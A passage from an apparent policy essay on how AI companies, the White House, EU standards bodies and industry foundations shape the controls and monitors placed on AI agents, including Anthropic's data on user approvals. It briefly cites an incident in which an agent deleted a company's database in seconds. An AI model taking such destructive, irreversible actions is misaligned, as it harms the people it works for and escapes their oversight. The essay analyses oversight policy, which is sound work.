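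That argument is convincing for any single design. If a provider proposed that a classifier alone was enough, CrowdStrike would have good reason to object. The argument is less reassuring where the companies agree, because competition does little to correct a preference that nearly all of them share. The trade associations and Anthropic, for example, all wanted voluntary guidance that avoids prescribing designs.

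### The White House accord

On 29 September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covered independent audits and protection against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

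The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after meeting Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls. The controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies committed to having "minimum internal standards" for these controls in place by 31 January 2027.

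This purpose doesn't favour either kind of control, since a company could pursue it with a sandbox, a model that watches other models, or both. The standards are internal, so each company is apparently free to decide what counts as the minimum. The White House also describes the controls as monitoring the models' alignment, which suggests detecting bad behaviour more than making it impossible.

The outside auditors could be a check, but the companies choose and presumably pay them, much as vendors chose their laboratories under the Common Criteria. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. Microsoft and Amazon aren't among the six companies. The first useful evidence will be the plans due at the end of December, if the companies publish enough detail for outsiders to see which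 limits a model can override.

### Europe's count of participants

Standards carry more legal weight in the European Union. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards in a joint committee. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

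The count shows that industry had a majority of the seats, but not that AI providers got the text they wanted. A company on the committee may buy AI rather than sell it, and national standards bodies vote on the finished standards. Demonstrating influence would require tracing each change in successive drafts to the member who proposed it, as Bernstein and colleagues did for Dual EC. They had documents that standards committees don't normally publish.

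The Act doesn't specify whether controls should use code or models. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, people must be able to oversee and stop the system, and must be made aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which describes approval fatigue quite well. But the high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so a typical coding agent or a shop's refund agent would fall outside it.

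### Foundations that providers pay for

Providers have a more direct role in the industry's own standards bodies. Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded that body within the Linux Foundation, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among its paying members.

The protocol lets the maker of a tool label an action as destructive or irreversible. Whoever builds the agent decides whether a policy engine uses that label to block the action or a model just takes it into account. Anthropic admits that support for narrower limits, such as letting an agent pay only certain recipients, is uneven. A shop that wants its refund limit enforced still has to write the rule itself.

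Anthropic argues that open protocols make AI companies compete for customers with better models and safer products, because no company can rely on integrations that it alone controls. Open protocols help customers switch providers more easily. They also benefit companies that sell models, such as Anthropic, because a model becomes more valuable when everything it connects to is free and open. Anthropic readily points out commercial interests when other companies control access. It warned NIST about intermediaries that might charge agents to visit websites and that have "commercial interests of their own in the outcome".

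Anthropic also suggested that government experts take "observer or advisory roles" in industry-led bodies. This would let the experts learn about problems early, and the protocol's rapid spread shows how much faster such bodies can work. But an observer can't reject a bad proposal, and NIST's contest to choose AES worked partly because NIST made the final decision.

Critics can join industry bodies. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, belongs to working groups at the Agentic AI Foundation and told NIST that many of its concerns had support there. As with the European count, membership alone doesn't show whether the institute changed any text.

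The Coalition for Secure AI, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, has concentrated on a part of the problem that suits fixed rules. Its *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) covers how agents identify themselves and what they can access, and leaves content-safety mechanisms and wider governance to others. Baracaldo lists identity management and role-based access control among traditional methods designed for deterministic enforcement. So a body funded by providers isn't simply promoting model judgment, though its advice on access control doesn't cover when a customer should rely on a classifier.

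OWASP, a charity with corporate members, publishes the list of ten agent risks that Microsoft used in advertising its toolkit. Many of the comments to NIST also cited the list. It helps designers think about what could go wrong, but it isn't a test that a product can pass or fail.

A standard couldn't sensibly require deterministic enforcement everywhere, because code can't enforce fuzzy policies. Baracaldo points out that somebody has to break even a law such as the EU's data-protection regulation into specific rules before machines can enforce it. The same is true of "least privilege" in the October practices. Most of the protection will depend on who writes those rules for a particular agent, which will often be the provider that sets the defaults.

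### What only the providers know

The best argument for involving providers is that they have usage data nobody else has. Anthropic told NIST that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4 per cent of its turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest ones. Without this data, a committee could easily have written a standard that wrongly assumed users read every prompt.

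But whoever holds the data also decides what to publish and how to interpret it. Anthropic concluded that designers should make agents easy to follow and interrupt rather than add ever more detailed approval prompts. That approach suits long, unattended runs and may be right for slow mistakes, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. Someone else with the same records might have concluded that irreversible actions need a fixed delay.

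Anthropic acknowledges that its users aren't representative, and asked NIST to encourage more companies to publish and to agree on common measures. This is probably the most useful request in its comment, and meeting it would also make Anthropic's own claims easier to check. The October practices partly address it by recommending that companies work with independent auditors, notify the government of control incidents and share information publicly. If companies do this, NIST could have its own evidence about which controls fail by the time it writes the agent overlay. Otherwise, it will have to rely largely on what the providers choose to tell it.
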